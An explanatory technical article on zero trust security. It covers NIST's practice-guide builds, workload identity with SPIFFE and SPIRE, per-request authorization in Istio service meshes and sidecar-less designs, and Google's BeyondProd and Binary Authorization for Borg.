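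Even this requires a good inventory. The policy engine will usually refuse a request if it lacks information about the subject or device, and most organizations have some equipment that a department bought without telling the IT staff. In 2020, after inviting vendors to present their products, Rose and colleagues concluded that the available technology was not mature enough for widespread adoption. No vendor offered a complete solution, and many products could exchange information only through proprietary interfaces that their owners could change.

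### Nineteen attempts to build it

NIST then built 19 working examples with 24 technology companies, including Microsoft, Google Cloud, Cisco and Zscaler. *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025), the practice guide also known as SP 1800-35, describes them. The laboratory contained four simulated enterprises, a branch office and a coffee shop from which simulated employees could connect. A testing tool from Mandiant imitated attackers to check whether the defences responded.

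The team's first three builds used existing identity systems as policy decision points and protected only on-premises resources. Three more builds added cloud resources, and the other thirteen used a wider range of designs. The team generally used the connections vendors already offered between their products instead of writing its own. The results are therefore good evidence of what a customer could build from products on the market, but weaker evidence of what a large engineering team like Google's could achieve.

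Many of the products in the first phase did not work together as the design required. Two of the first three builds could check the user and the laptop, and repeat these checks during a session, but they never verified the identity or health of the server that held the data. In a later build around Zscaler's products, the team couldn't calculate trust scores because no participating company had a suitable scoring product that would connect to Zscaler's. An organization that chooses a score-based algorithm might therefore find that its products can't run it.

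Another build connected device management software from Microsoft and Forescout. Microsoft's software could send Forescout's an alert when a laptop failed a security check, but Forescout's couldn't send alerts back. If Forescout's scanner found a problem first, Microsoft's login service might continue to accept the faulty device if it wasn't connected to Microsoft's directory.

The larger difficulty was that a zero trust architecture often has several policy decision points, each with its own rules and sources of information. Borchert and colleagues found that these decision points typically don't share information. One might have a record that a laptop is out of date, while another has a record of suspicious behavior by its user, and neither has both. This also weakens contextual evaluation. If the personnel records were split between two systems with separate decision points, an intruder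 could take 60 from each in a day without exceeding the daily limit of 100 in either. Administrators also have no single place to read the organization's whole policy.

Brian Soby, chief technology officer of the security company AppOmni, argues in Help Net Security's *19 ways to build zero trust* that many zero trust plans overlook another group of decision points, the rules within software-as-a-service (SaaS) applications about who may see what. He says attackers have exploited these rules to bypass incomplete zero trust systems. AppOmni sells protection for such applications, so Soby has a commercial interest in this argument, but it fits what the NIST team found in the laboratory.

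The builds show that particular functions work, such as ending a session when a laptop fails a security check, but they do not measure how many break-ins zero trust prevents. Rose and colleagues noted in 2020 that ways to compare its success with that of older strategies were still needed.

NIST paid less attention to programs that request access than to people, at least at first. Both NIST documents count services and other software as subjects, but SP 800-207 leaves open how automated administration tools should authenticate. NIST covers calls between services in a supplement, SP 800-207A. In the practice guide, one of the eight groups of demonstrations covers services that call each other, whether in an organization's own data centre, in the cloud or in neighbouring containers (isolated packages of running software). The team left this group out of the first three builds and two of the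 next three, but included it in the plans for the last thirteen.

These demonstrations assume that the organization can already identify and authenticate both services, so the policy engine only has to decide whether one may call the other. This is a large assumption because many programs still prove their identity with only a stored password.

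## How does a program prove its identity without a stored password?

Suppose an online shop's payments service needs to open a database. Traditionally, an administrator would give the service a password and store it in a configuration file, where an intruder might find it. The shop could move the password into a *vault*, a server that stores secrets and gives them to authorized programs. But the vault has to check that a request comes from the payments service, so the service needs a second password. If the shop stores the second password in another vault, the service needs a third password to open that vault.

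This is the *first-secret problem*. *Workload Identity Practices* (Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, describes it as "requiring a credential to obtain a credential". A program can get around this problem because other systems already hold information about it. A cloud provider has a record of every machine it rents out, and the machine's operating system has a record of every process running on it. *Attestation* is evidence of this kind, gathered by something other than the process itself, that an authority can use to issue the process an identity. The payments service then doesn't have to supply its own secret.

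### A name and a way to prove it

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a set of open specifications for such identities, and SPIRE is the software that implements them. Both deal with *workloads*, which are running pieces of software such as a service or a container.

A workload's name is its *SPIFFE ID*, which has the form `spiffe://trust-domain/path`. The SPIFFE specification gives the example `spiffe://staging.example.com/payments/web-fe`. The *trust domain*, `staging.example.com`, is the part of an organization that issues the name, in this case an environment for testing software before release. The path, `/payments/web-fe`, identifies the web front end of the payments service. Administrators decide what the path means and can use a random string if they prefer to keep the details in a separate database.

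Each trust domain has an authority that signs identities with its own private keys. The matching public keys make up the *trust bundle*, which other workloads use to verify those identities. Nobody registers the names of trust domains centrally, so two companies could both choose `production`. Neither could impersonate the other, because their keys would differ, but they also couldn't connect their domains.

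Anyone can type a SPIFFE ID, so a workload needs a way to prove that the name belongs to it. An *SVID* (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document) contains the SPIFFE ID and the authority's signature. The two established kinds are the X.509-SVID, which is a certificate in the standard X.509 format, and the JWT-SVID, which is a signed piece of text called a JSON Web Token.

| | X.509-SVID | JWT-SVID |
|---|---|---|
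| Form | Certificate | Bearer token |
| How a workload uses it | Proves that it holds the matching private key | Sends the token with a request |
| What a thief needs | The private key | The token |
| Default lifetime in SPIRE | 1 hour | 5 minutes |

The SPIFFE project recommends X.509-SVIDs over JWT-SVIDs whenever possible because JWT-SVIDs are tokens that can be stolen. X.509-SVIDs also work with the encrypted connections that most programming languages already support. JWT-SVIDs are useful when a load balancer or proxy stands between two workloads. If a load balancer ends the payments service's encrypted connection and opens a new one to the database, the database receives only the load balancer's certificate, but the payments service's token can still travel with the request to the database.

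A newer kind of SVID, the WIT-SVID, travels with a request like a JWT-SVID, but the workload must also prove that it holds a private key, as with an X.509-SVID. SPIFFE's *WIT-SVID* specification is still at the "incubating" stage, and SPIRE supports it only as an experimental option.

### Starting the payments service

Suppose the shop runs its payments service on a machine rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and uses Kubernetes, a system that distributes containers across many machines. Before the service starts, an administrator creates a *registration entry* on the SPIRE server. The entry links the name `spiffe://example.org/payments` to the machines that may host the service and to a list of process properties called *selectors*. A process must match every selector to receive the name. Here, it must run in the Kubernetes namespace `shop`, a named section of the system, and under the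 service account `payments`.

SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes what happens next:

1. A *node agent*, SPIRE's helper program, starts on the machine and connects to the SPIRE server. It already has a copy of the trust bundle, so it can verify that it has reached the right server.
2. The node agent obtains an instance identity document from AWS, which describes the machine, and sends it to the server.
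3. The server confirms with AWS that the document is valid and issues the node agent its own SVID. This completes *node attestation*.
4. The server sends the node agent the registration entries for this machine. The node agent requests the SVIDs for those workloads in advance and stores them.
5. The payments service starts and requests its identity through the *Workload API*, a local connection to the node agent. It sends no password.
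6. The node agent gets the caller's process number from the operating system. It uses that number to look up the process's other properties, including the namespace and service account that Kubernetes has recorded for it.
7. The node agent compares these properties with the selectors. If they all match, it gives the payments service its SVID, the private key and the trust bundle. This completes *workload attestation*.

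Node attestation can use other evidence. A node agent in a Kubernetes cluster can present a token that Kubernetes issued to it. On a company's own hardware, the agent can prove it has access to a private key in the machine's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip. If none of these is available, an administrator can create a *join token*, a secret that works once and expires after ten minutes by default.

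A join token is still a first secret, though a short-lived one. The other methods depend on earlier trust in the cloud provider, in Kubernetes or in whoever put a certificate on the chip. The node agent also needs a trustworthy copy of the trust bundle. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* describes a setting that lets the agent skip checking the server in step 1, but warns that an attacker on the network could then take control. SPIRE therefore moves the first-secret problem from individual services to machines and the systems that run them. This is still a large improvement, because developers no longer have to put a password in each service, and the evidence for a machine is harder to copy than a line in a configuration file.

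Recent flaws in SPIRE show how much depends on node attestation. In spring 2026, its developers fixed an error in the AWS check. According to NewReleases' *github spiffe/spire v1.14.6*, the server verified the signature on one copy of the identity document but read the machine's identity from another copy, which an attacker could alter. Anyone who controlled one AWS machine could therefore impersonate any other. The same release fixed an error that let several node agents use one join token at the same moment. Soon afterwards, the developers fixed a similar flaw in the check for Microsoft Azure, as NewReleases' *github spiffe/spire v1.15.1* reports. In the AWS and Azure cases, the cryptography was sound, but the server applied it to the wrong document or certificate.

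### Expiry and renewal

An X.509-SVID is valid for one hour by default, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*. The node agent renews it halfway through, so the payments service automatically gets a new certificate about every 30 minutes. The server also replaces its own signing key, which has a default lifetime of 24 hours.

Short certificate lifetimes limit how long a thief can use a stolen key, but they make workloads more dependent on the SPIRE server. If the server fails just before a renewal, the payments service has about 30 minutes before its certificate expires. A company can configure SPIRE to tolerate an outage of at least 24 hours, but SPIRE then requires certificates that last at least 36 hours, and a stolen key could remain useful for that long.

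Expiry also affects what belongs in an SVID. If an SVID listed the payments service's permission to issue refunds, that permission would stay listed until the SVID expired, even if an administrator had already withdrawn it. The SPIFFE specification therefore advises against including information that might change, such as roles and access policies. A SPIFFE ID normally stays the same for as long as the workload runs. The workload's permissions can go in a separate policy, which an administrator can change at once.

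### Working with another trust domain

The shop may also need to send transactions to a bank that has its own SPIRE server. *Federation* lets workloads in one trust domain verify identities from another. Each server publishes its trust bundle at a web address and regularly downloads the other's. The shop's administrator also lists the bank's trust domain in the registration entry for the payments service, so the service receives the bank's bundle.

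When the bank's service presents its SVID, the payments service checks it with the bank's keys. If the payments service has no bundle of keys for the SVID's trust domain, it treats the caller as untrusted, as the SPIFFE specification requires. It doesn't use the bank's keys to check names in the shop's own domain, so an intruder who controls the bank's authority can't impersonate the shop's database service.

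Federation proves only who is calling. If the bank's SVIDs contain a role called "admin", the shop shouldn't assume that the caller is an administrator at the shop. The SPIFFE specification also considers two businesses that share a customer. Suppose the shop's storage service releases customer data only if an SVID states that the customer has logged in. If the shop accepted such statements from the bank, an intruder at the bank could claim that any customer had logged in and download the data.

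### Cloud identities and the IETF's work

A company that uses a single cloud may not need SPIRE. The largest cloud providers run an *instance metadata service* that a program can reach at a local address, often 169.254.169.254. The program requests a credential from the service and can use it to access other resources in the same cloud. The provider issues and renews the credentials, so the company doesn't have to operate a SPIRE server or install node agents. To access a resource elsewhere, such as a database in another cloud, the program first exchanges its credential for one that the other cloud accepts.

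This convenience has drawbacks. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho note that the credential is often a bearer token, although some providers restrict where it works or require further proof. If the service identifies callers only by their machine's network address, any process on that machine can get the same identity. SPIRE can distinguish processes on one machine, for example by their user account. An attacker can also trick a vulnerable application into fetching the local address and revealing the reply. Requiring a special header that the attacker can't add to the request makes this harder.

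Kubernetes also has its own identities, called service accounts, and gives each container a token for one. The token can become invalid early if Kubernetes deletes the container, but a recipient detects this only if it checks the token with Kubernetes. If it verifies only the signature, it may keep accepting the token after the container is gone.

The IETF's WIMSE group (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments) wants to standardize how workloads identify themselves across these platforms. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) uses the same building blocks as SPIFFE: a trust domain, a name within it and a credential that proves the name. A SPIFFE ID is already a valid WIMSE name. The architecture doesn't prescribe how a workload gets its first credential, and SPIRE's attestation is one option. The group is concentrating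 on a standard credential tied to a private key and on ways to present it. The WIT-SVID is based on this credential.

The WIMSE standard is still unfinished. IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* page listed seven active working group drafts in June 2026. According to API Evangelist, a site that follows standards for communication between programs, none had become an RFC (the IETF's form of final publication), although the architecture had been revised eight times since April 2024. A company that wants an independent system today would do better to choose SPIFFE, whose specifications for names and X.509-SVIDs are already in use, and watch how WIMSE develops.

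SPIFFE is a graduated project of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which also hosts Kubernetes. Graduation is the foundation's highest maturity level and good evidence that companies use the software seriously, but it doesn't show how many do or at what scale. SPIRE's default settings allow a rough estimate of the signing load. If a company has 10,000 X.509-SVIDs and renews each one every 30 minutes, its server signs 20,000 an hour, or fewer than six a second. By default, SPIRE accepts up to 500 signing requests a second from a single network address. The load estimate is calculated, not measured, and it leaves out database work and any rush of requests after an outage.

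### What an SVID proves

A valid SVID from the payments service shows the database that a process with the registered properties was running on a known machine when the node agent handed over the SVID. It doesn't show that the process is working as intended. Suppose an attacker exploits a flaw in how the payments service reads uploaded receipts to run commands inside the service. The process still has the same process ID, user account and Kubernetes service account, so the node agent will give it a genuine SVID, which the attacker can use.

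Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho warn that attackers commonly obtain credentials through the workload itself rather than by attacking the system that issues them. An administrator can tie a service's identity to a particular container image, the package the service starts from, so that a different program can't get it. But the approved image may contain a flaw that attackers can exploit, and attestation can't determine whether its code deserves trust. That requires code provenance, a record of how the program was written, reviewed and built.

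A valid SVID also does not grant permission, as Salowey and colleagues caution. The shop's image-resizing service has a valid SVID too, so the database still needs a policy that denies that service access to card transactions.

Attestation can also fail, most obviously if an intruder gains full control of a machine. The node agent there holds the private keys for its workloads, so the intruder can take them all. The SPIRE server limits the damage by sending each node agent only the entries for its own machine. But because Kubernetes moves containers between machines, an administrator may have registered the payments service for all 200 machines in a cluster. By default, every node agent then fetches a payments SVID in advance, even where the service isn't running, so an intruder who controls any of the machines can impersonate the service. Restricting the service to a few dedicated machines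 would make this much less likely.

Loose selectors can give programs the wrong identity even without a break-in. If the only selector is a Unix user account that several programs share, they can all get the payments identity. Kubernetes assigns a default service account to containers for which nobody has chosen one, so an entry that uses this account would give the payments identity to every such container in the namespace. Creating a separate service account for each service and adding selectors where necessary solves this, but somebody then has to keep the entries up to date. A company can also authorize a *delegate*, a program that gets SVIDs for workloads that the node agent can't attest directly. SPIFFE warns that a delegate can impersonate every workload whose SVIDs it obtains, so a mistake involving a delegate can matter more than a loose selector.

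An intruder who takes over the SPIRE server could do the most damage, because the server can issue an SVID for any name in its trust domain. Short SVID lifetimes offer little protection while the intruder can keep issuing new ones. Storing the signing keys in a separate key management service makes them harder to steal, but an intruder who controls the server may still be able to request signatures. A company can also create separate trust domains for testing and production, so that an intruder who takes over the testing server can't use it to issue SVIDs for production names.

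As with any bearer token, a thief who copies a JWT-SVID from a log can use it. The recipient can also misuse a token. If the payments service sends the accounting service a token that the fraud-detection service also accepts, the accounting service can forward it and pose as the payments service. Issuing each token for a single recipient prevents this, and the default lifetime of five minutes gives a thief little time to use a stolen token. A company that doesn't need JWT-SVIDs can switch them off.

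Identical copies of a service, called *replicas*, usually share a name. If a shop runs ten copies of its payments service, the registration entry would match all of them. SPIFFE even allows copies on the same machine to share a single WIT-SVID. Sharing is harmless if the copies are interchangeable, because they need the same permissions and it doesn't matter which one handles an order. It is unsuitable if the copies do different tasks, such as when ten copies of a document-processing program each work for a different client. A policy based on their shared name can't limit each copy to its own client's files, and the logs may not show which copy opened a file. Salowey and colleagues therefore allow a name to refer to either a whole workload or a single running instance, and they advise administrators to account for the difference when writing access policies.

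## How are calls between services checked one by one?

When a customer checks out, the shop's orders service calls its payments service. Both have certificates that prove their names, but the shop still has to check whether the orders service is allowed to make this particular call. If its programmers wrote that check into every service, they would have to rewrite it in each programming language the shop uses and update every copy when the rules change.

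A *service mesh* moves the check into proxies that run outside the services' own code. Chandramouli and Butcher (2023) describe how to do this in *A Zero Trust Architecture Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications* (SP 800-207A), NIST's supplement on calls between services. They want enforcement points that nobody can bypass, that an organization can verify, and that are independent of the application's code. A separate proxy is clearly independent of the code, but ensuring that every request goes through it is harder.

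### Proxies and the control plane

The proxies make up the mesh's data plane and carry the calls. The control plane sends them their certificates and rules. Chandramouli and Butcher describe three kinds of proxy, all of which act as policy enforcement points:

- An *ingress proxy* checks requests that come into the cluster (a group of machines that Kubernetes manages as one), for example from a customer's phone.
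- A *sidecar proxy* runs beside each copy of a service and checks calls between services in the cluster.
- An *egress proxy* checks calls that leave the cluster, for example from payments to a bank. It can also hold the certificate that the bank expects, so that the payments service never has to handle it.

According to Istio's *Security*, each proxy in this widely used open-source mesh evaluates the rules itself. The policy decision point and the enforcement point are therefore in the same program, and a call doesn't normally wait for a central server. When an administrator changes a rule, the control plane sends the change to the proxies almost in real time, but they may not all receive it at once. One copy of the payments service may briefly accept a call that another refuses.

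### One call from orders to payments

The orders service sends an ordinary, unencrypted web request, as if there were no mesh. Istio then handles it as follows:

1. Istio redirects the request to the orders sidecar.
2. The orders sidecar contacts the payments sidecar and starts a *mutual TLS* (mTLS) handshake. TLS is the encryption that protects web pages. On the web, usually only the site presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, both ends present one and prove that they hold the matching private key.
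3. The orders sidecar checks that the name in the other certificate is allowed to run the payments service.
4. The two sidecars finish setting up the encrypted connection, and the orders sidecar sends the request through it.
5. The payments sidecar takes the caller's name from its certificate. Here it is `cluster.local/ns/shop/sa/orders`, which means the service account `orders` in the namespace `shop`.
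6. The payments sidecar reads the request's method and path and compares them with its policy. If the policy allows the request, the sidecar passes it to the payments service. Otherwise it returns an error.

Step 3 protects against a server impersonating the payments service. An intruder might steal the image-resizing service's key and certificate, then divert the shop's internal traffic to their own server. The certificate is genuine, but it names the image-resizing service, which isn't authorized to run payments, so the orders sidecar ends the handshake before sending any card details.

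For step 6, Chandramouli and Butcher give a short example policy, which lets one service call another on port 443, but only to use the method GET on the path `/public`. With the shop's names, it looks like this:

```yaml
selector:
  matchLabels:
    app: payments
action: ALLOW
rules:
- from:
  - source:
      principals: ["cluster.local/ns/shop/sa/orders"]
  to:
  - operation:
      ports: ["443"]
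      methods: ["GET"]
      paths: ["/public"]
```

On the web, a GET request reads something, and a POST request usually creates or changes something. Suppose `/public` returns the list of cards the shop accepts.

| Caller's name | Request on port 443 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `orders` | GET `/public` | Allowed |
| `orders` | POST `/public` | Refused, wrong method |
| `orders` | GET `/refunds` | Refused, wrong path |
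| `images` | GET `/public` | Refused, wrong caller |

Once a service has at least one ALLOW policy, Istio refuses any request that matches none of them, so the policy doesn't have to list which requests to refuse. To charge a card, the orders service would need another rule, perhaps for POST on `/charges`.

### What a connection check misses

Mutual TLS and per-request authorization are separate checks, though they are easy to confuse because the same proxy often does both. Mutual TLS authenticates a *connection*, so if orders sends 500 requests over one connection, the payments sidecar doesn't authenticate orders again for each request. Chandramouli and Butcher write that services would ideally authenticate every request, but that this would slow applications too much. They recommend closing connections regularly instead, after as little as 15 to 30 minutes.

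The payments sidecar can still *authorize* all 500 requests separately, because it decrypts and reads each one. A proxy that doesn't read requests can only decide whether the orders service may connect to the payments service on a given port. In the standard numbering of network functions, a check on the connection is a Layer 4 check, and a check on a request's content is a Layer 7 check.

Mostafaei and Van Liempd (2026), in *Meshlib*, show the difference between Layer 4 and Layer 7 rules with a login service that looks up accounts in a user management service. The login service needs to send POST requests to `/users/user-by-username`, but the user management service also accepts them at `/users/create-user` on the same port. An intruder who takes over the login service can use its legitimate connection to create an account and use that account to return later. A Layer 4 rule can't stop this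 without also stopping logins. A Layer 7 rule can, but somebody has to write it. Mostafaei and Van Liempd used 126 policies for a test application with 37 services.

Layer 7 checks also require the proxy to parse the request's protocol. Istio can parse web requests, but many databases use their own protocols. For MongoDB, Istio can limit which services connect and on which port, but it ignores any condition about methods or paths. If the payments service keeps its records in such a database, the database's own permissions have to control which records the service can read.

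### A service that acts for many customers

Suppose the payments service also stores receipts, and a rule lets the orders service read them. The orders service serves every customer, so the rule lets it read everyone's receipts. If a bug in the orders service mixes up two customer numbers, Ana may get Ben's receipt, even though the certificate is valid and the policy allows the call. An intruder who controls the orders service could download all the receipts.

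Chandramouli and Butcher therefore want services to check the customer as well as the calling service. When Ana logs in, the shop gives her browser a short-lived credential. The shop's internal systems exchange this credential for a JSON Web Token that names Ana. Orders attaches the token to its call to payments, where the sidecar can verify the token's signature without contacting the login system. The payments side then checks that the receipt belongs to Ana.

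Chandramouli and Butcher consider the sidecar a particularly effective place for user checks. It works well for rejecting forged tokens but, as with BeyondCorp's access proxy, decisions about individual records belong in the application behind it or in a separate authorization system.

The shop's programmers also have to make the orders service attach the token, because Istio doesn't do this for them. By default, Istio rejects a request with an invalid token but accepts one with no token, so an intruder could leave it out unless an administrator adds a policy that requires it.

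Some organizations check users only at the ingress gateway, where outside traffic enters the cluster. The documentation for Big Bang, a US Defense Department software platform, describes both checking logins at the gateway and checking them in front of each application. Checking at the gateway is simpler to manage, but an intruder already inside the cluster may be able to call the payments service without going through it.

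User tokens limit what an intruder in the orders service can do, but they are normally bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. The intruder can collect the tokens of customers who are shopping at the time and use them until they expire, but can't read other customers' receipts. Tying each token to one transaction limits the intruder further, and Google has its own signed tickets for calls that a service makes on a user's behalf. These measures don't help with a nightly job that settles accounts. No customer triggers the job, so the payments service can check only the job's own identity, although SP 800-207A assumes that a user's action triggers every request.

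### Why the firewall rules stay

SP 800-207A calls rules about addresses and ports *network-tier policies*, and rules about the names of services and users *identity-tier policies*. Suppose the orders service runs in a rented cloud and the payments service runs in the shop's own data centre. A network-tier policy might let 10.100.2.3 connect to 10.1.2.3 on port 15443. An identity-tier policy might let orders read `/public` from payments. Kubernetes often moves containers, which changes their addresses, so rules about individual addresses soon go out of date. A service keeps its name when it moves, so the identity-tier policy still applies. That policy is also easier to read, and an administrator can test it by sending a request.

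Chandramouli and Butcher recommend using both firewalls and identity rules. For the shop, the firewalls would allow only one route between the two sites, from the egress gateway in the cloud to the ingress gateway in the data centre. Identity rules would determine which services can use that route and for what. If the shop later adds a returns service, an administrator writes an identity rule for it and does not have to change the firewalls.

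They give several reasons for not relying on identity rules alone:

- Regulations and industry standards still require network controls. One example is PCI DSS, the security standard for payment cards.
- Service names often belong to one platform, which makes it difficult to apply the same rules in an old data centre and in several clouds.
- A caller's location can help an organization judge how risky a request is.

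These are mostly practical reasons, and the first would disappear if the standards changed. Istio's *Security Best Practices* gives a stronger security argument. An application and its sidecar run so close together that the application may be able to switch off or replace the sidecar. An intruder who controls the orders service can therefore send traffic that never passes through its sidecar. The intruder can't switch off or replace the payments sidecar, because it runs beside a different service. Istio guarantees only that a caller can't bypass the sidecar of the service it is calling.

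The shop should therefore enforce its rules about payments at the payments sidecar. This doesn't work for calls to the internet, because the shop doesn't control the receiving end. For those calls, Istio recommends a network policy that lets only the egress gateway connect to the outside. If the intruder in the orders service bypasses the orders sidecar and tries to send customer data to an outside server, the network blocks the connection.

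### Meshes without sidecars

With sidecars, a shop that runs 300 copies of its services also runs 300 proxies. Some newer meshes share proxies between services or put the checks inside the application. SP 800-207A, published in 2023, does not cover these sidecar-less meshes because organizations had only begun to deploy them.

Istio's version is called *ambient mode*. Its developers declared it ready for general use in late 2024, and youngju.dev (2026), a personal blog, says it is becoming the default choice for new meshes. Red Hat now supports it in its commercial version of Istio. But Alibaba Cloud's *Choose a data plane mode*, updated in March 2026, still calls sidecars the most mature and stable option. InfoQ's *Istio Evolves for the AI Era* (2026) reports that ambient meshes spanning several clusters had only reached beta by spring 2026. Ambient mode is therefore easier to recommend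 for a single cluster than for a company spread over several sites, the case SP 800-207A mainly considers.

Red Hat's *Istio ambient mode* explains that ambient mode splits the sidecar's work between two proxies. A *ztunnel* on each machine handles mutual TLS and Layer 4 rules for all workloads on that machine. An optional *waypoint* proxy applies Layer 7 rules for a service account or a whole namespace. The rule that limits the orders service to GET requests on `/public` needs a waypoint in front of the payments service.

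If an administrator gives that rule to a ztunnel by mistake, the ztunnel blocks more calls than intended. According to Ambient Mesh's *Authorization policies with ztunnel*, an ALLOW rule with a method or path never matches, and a DENY rule applies without those conditions. The mistake would probably break the checkout, but it wouldn't let an intruder in.

To stop callers from bypassing a waypoint, Istio's *Migrate policies* advises adding a rule at the receiving ztunnel that refuses connections from anything other than the waypoint. The ztunnel can enforce this because it only has to check the name on the connection. But payments then receives its calls from the waypoint instead of directly from orders. Istio 1.30, released in 2026, added an optional setting that makes the waypoint include the original caller's identity in the request.

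Ambient Mesh, which promotes the technology, reports without giving a figure that Layer 4 features are enough for a large percentage of mesh users. If this is right, many companies have encrypted connections and verified service names without authorizing each request.

Other sidecar-less designs read requests in different places:

| Design | Where it enforces Layer 7 rules | What one compromised enforcement point exposes |
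|---|---|---|
| Sidecars | A proxy beside each copy of a service | That copy |
| Istio ambient mode | A waypoint, if there is one | The services behind that waypoint |
| Cilium | One shared proxy on each machine | The services on that machine |
| Proxyless gRPC | A library inside the application | The application itself |

Cilium handles Layer 4 rules in the operating system's kernel, but sends requests that need Layer 7 checks through the shared proxy. Mostafaei and Van Liempd's Meshlib is an add-on for Cilium that moves these checks into a library in the receiving application, which has to read the request anyway. Cilium keeps using the proxy for services that don't have the library, and for those whose library hasn't yet confirmed that it has installed the current policy.

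Chandramouli, Butcher and Callaghan (2024) compared the four designs in a NIST draft, *Service Mesh Proxy Models for Cloud-Native Applications*. They rated the impact and likelihood of ten threats from 1 to 3, multiplied the two ratings for each threat and added up the results, so lower scores are better. Sidecars scored 23, proxyless gRPC 28 and a shared proxy on each machine 37. Nine of the sidecars' points were for heavy memory and processor use, which is mainly an efficiency problem rather than a security one.

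These scores are expert judgements, not measurements, but the reasoning behind them is convincing. Code that reads web requests is complicated and handles text that an attacker can write. Most past vulnerabilities in Envoy, the proxy that Istio and Cilium both use, were in this code. If every service on a machine shares one proxy, a single flaw can expose them all. Chandramouli and colleagues therefore recommend sidecars for the most critical applications and say ambient mode is probably the best compromise for medium-risk ones. The shop could keep a sidecar for payments and use ambient mode for image resizing, since Istio allows services in the two modes to call each other.

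### Common mistakes

An administrator can install a mesh and still leave most of the checks off. By default, Istio's proxies run in *permissive mode*, which accepts both mutual TLS and unencrypted connections. This helps during a migration, when some callers don't have a proxy yet, but the administrator has to switch to strict mode afterwards. In a small test of strict mode in *Microsegmented Cloud Network Architecture Using Open-Source Tools for a Zero Trust Foundation* (2024), a caller with a sidecar proxy got a normal response, and a caller without one couldn't connect.

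Permissive mode can also undermine policies, because an unencrypted caller has no certificate and so no verified name. A rule that allows only `orders` still blocks such a caller, but a rule that denies only `images` may let the image-resizing service in if it connects without encryption.

Strict mode doesn't limit what authenticated services can do. If a service has no authorization policy, Istio allows every request, so any workload with a valid certificate could request a refund from the payments service. A policy that allows everything has much the same effect, because the narrower ALLOW rules beside it make no difference. An administrator may add such a policy to get the checkout working during an outage and forget to remove it. Istio recommends starting with a policy that allows nothing and adding the calls that each service needs. A forgotten rule then causes an outage, which people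 notice, rather than an opening for an intruder that they may miss.

To find out which calls are needed, Chandramouli and Butcher suggest recording the calls that services make today and turning them into rules. This is practical, but the record may miss a job that runs once a year or include calls made by an intruder who is already inside.

A policy can fail if the proxy and the application interpret a path differently. Istio's documentation gives the example of a rule that denies `/data/secret`. A request for `/data//secret` doesn't match the rule, so the proxy lets it through, but many applications treat the two slashes as one and return the secret. Istio can standardize paths before it checks them, but it doesn't merge slashes by default. Listing the paths to allow is safer than listing the ones to deny, because the proxy then refuses a path with an unexpected spelling.

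Some traffic never reaches the sidecar. Istio redirects only TCP, which carries most web traffic, and not UDP, which many video and voice calls use. It also doesn't redirect incoming connections on port 22, the usual SSH port, or on any ports an administrator has excluded.

There is little evidence about how often companies make these mistakes. *Security Issues and Challenges in Service Meshes* (2020) examined Istio, Linkerd and Consul themselves, not companies' installations of them. It concluded that misconfiguration and missing security features made numerous attacks possible, and attributed this to the design of the meshes. Istio's permissive default is still in place six years later.

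*Inside Job* (2025) examined the network settings of real Kubernetes applications, but not their mesh policies. A missing network policy was among the most common faults. The ten applications with the most misconfigurations all lacked one and had several open ports that their configuration didn't declare. Nine of the ten also connected directly to the host machine's network. Some other applications had network policies that were too loose to block access to the faulty ports.

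## Can a service be trusted because of how its code was built?

A service mesh checks which service is calling, but not what code that service is running. Suppose an engineer who is allowed to deploy the shop's payments service adds code that saves a copy of every card number, then deploys the altered version as `payments`. It gets a genuine certificate, and the other services accept its calls.

In December 2019, Google made public BeyondProd, its approach to trusting services in its own data centres. Under BeyondCorp, an employee's access depends on their identity and laptop, not on the office network. *BeyondProd* (Baker, 2020) applies the same idea to services. Trust in a service should depend on its identity and its code provenance, the record of how its code was written, reviewed and built, not on its address in the production network. For services that handle sensitive data, Google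 normally refuses to issue the service's identity to a program that lacks an acceptable provenance record.

### One request for an address book

Suppose Ana is writing an email in Gmail, which needs her address book from a separate service, Google Contacts. Google's description of BeyondProd, last updated in May 2024, sets out the steps for a request like this:

1. Ana's phone connects to the *Google Front End*, a group of proxies at the edge of Google's network. They absorb attempts to overload the site and forward her request to Gmail.
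2. Gmail sends Ana's login credential, such as a browser cookie, to a central identity service. If the credential is valid, Gmail gets back an *end-user context ticket*, a short-lived cryptographic statement that the request comes from Ana.
3. Gmail calls Contacts over ALTS (Application Layer Transport Security), Google's own equivalent of mutual TLS, and attaches the ticket.
4. Contacts checks that Gmail's certificate is valid, that Gmail may call Contacts and present tickets, that the ticket is valid, and that Ana may see the data. If any check fails, it refuses the request.
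5. If Contacts needs data from another service, it passes the ticket on, and that service runs its own checks.

Unlike an ordinary service certificate, the one in step 4 lets Contacts infer that Gmail's program passed Google's code checks and that the machine running it passed a check when it started.

The ticket does the same job as the shop's customer tokens. Google acknowledges that without it, Gmail could request any user's contacts at any time. Contacts returns data only for the user named in the ticket, which protects everyone who isn't using Gmail during a break-in. Services in Google Cloud, which rents computers to other companies, typically call each other using special service accounts instead of tickets.

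Google started developing ALTS in 2007, when TLS still supported old protocols that didn't meet Google's security standards. According to *Application Layer Transport Security* (2017), Google's services were making on the order of 10 billion calls a second. Borg, Google's container scheduler and the model for Kubernetes, replaces each workload's certificate about every two days, compared with every 30 minutes in SPIRE's default settings. Many production certificates have no expiry date, because a machine with a wrong clock might reject valid ones and cause an outage. Google instead sends every machine a list of revoked certificates. This design depends on quick revocation, because a thief can use a stolen key until Google adds its certificate to the list.

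### One change to the code

*Binary Authorization for Borg* (BAB) is the check that connects a service's identity to its code. Google built it mainly against insiders, meaning employees who misuse their access or attackers who have stolen an employee's credentials. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes how a change, for example to Contacts, reaches production:

1. An engineer writes the change, and at least one other engineer reviews and approves it.
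2. The engineer checks the change in to Google's central source code repository.
3. A central build system turns the source into a program in a locked-down environment that the engineer can't interfere with. It signs a certificate listing the sources, the build settings and a *hash* of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
4. The engineer asks Borg to run the program as Contacts. Borg's central controller asks BAB whether the program and its configuration meet the policy for that identity.
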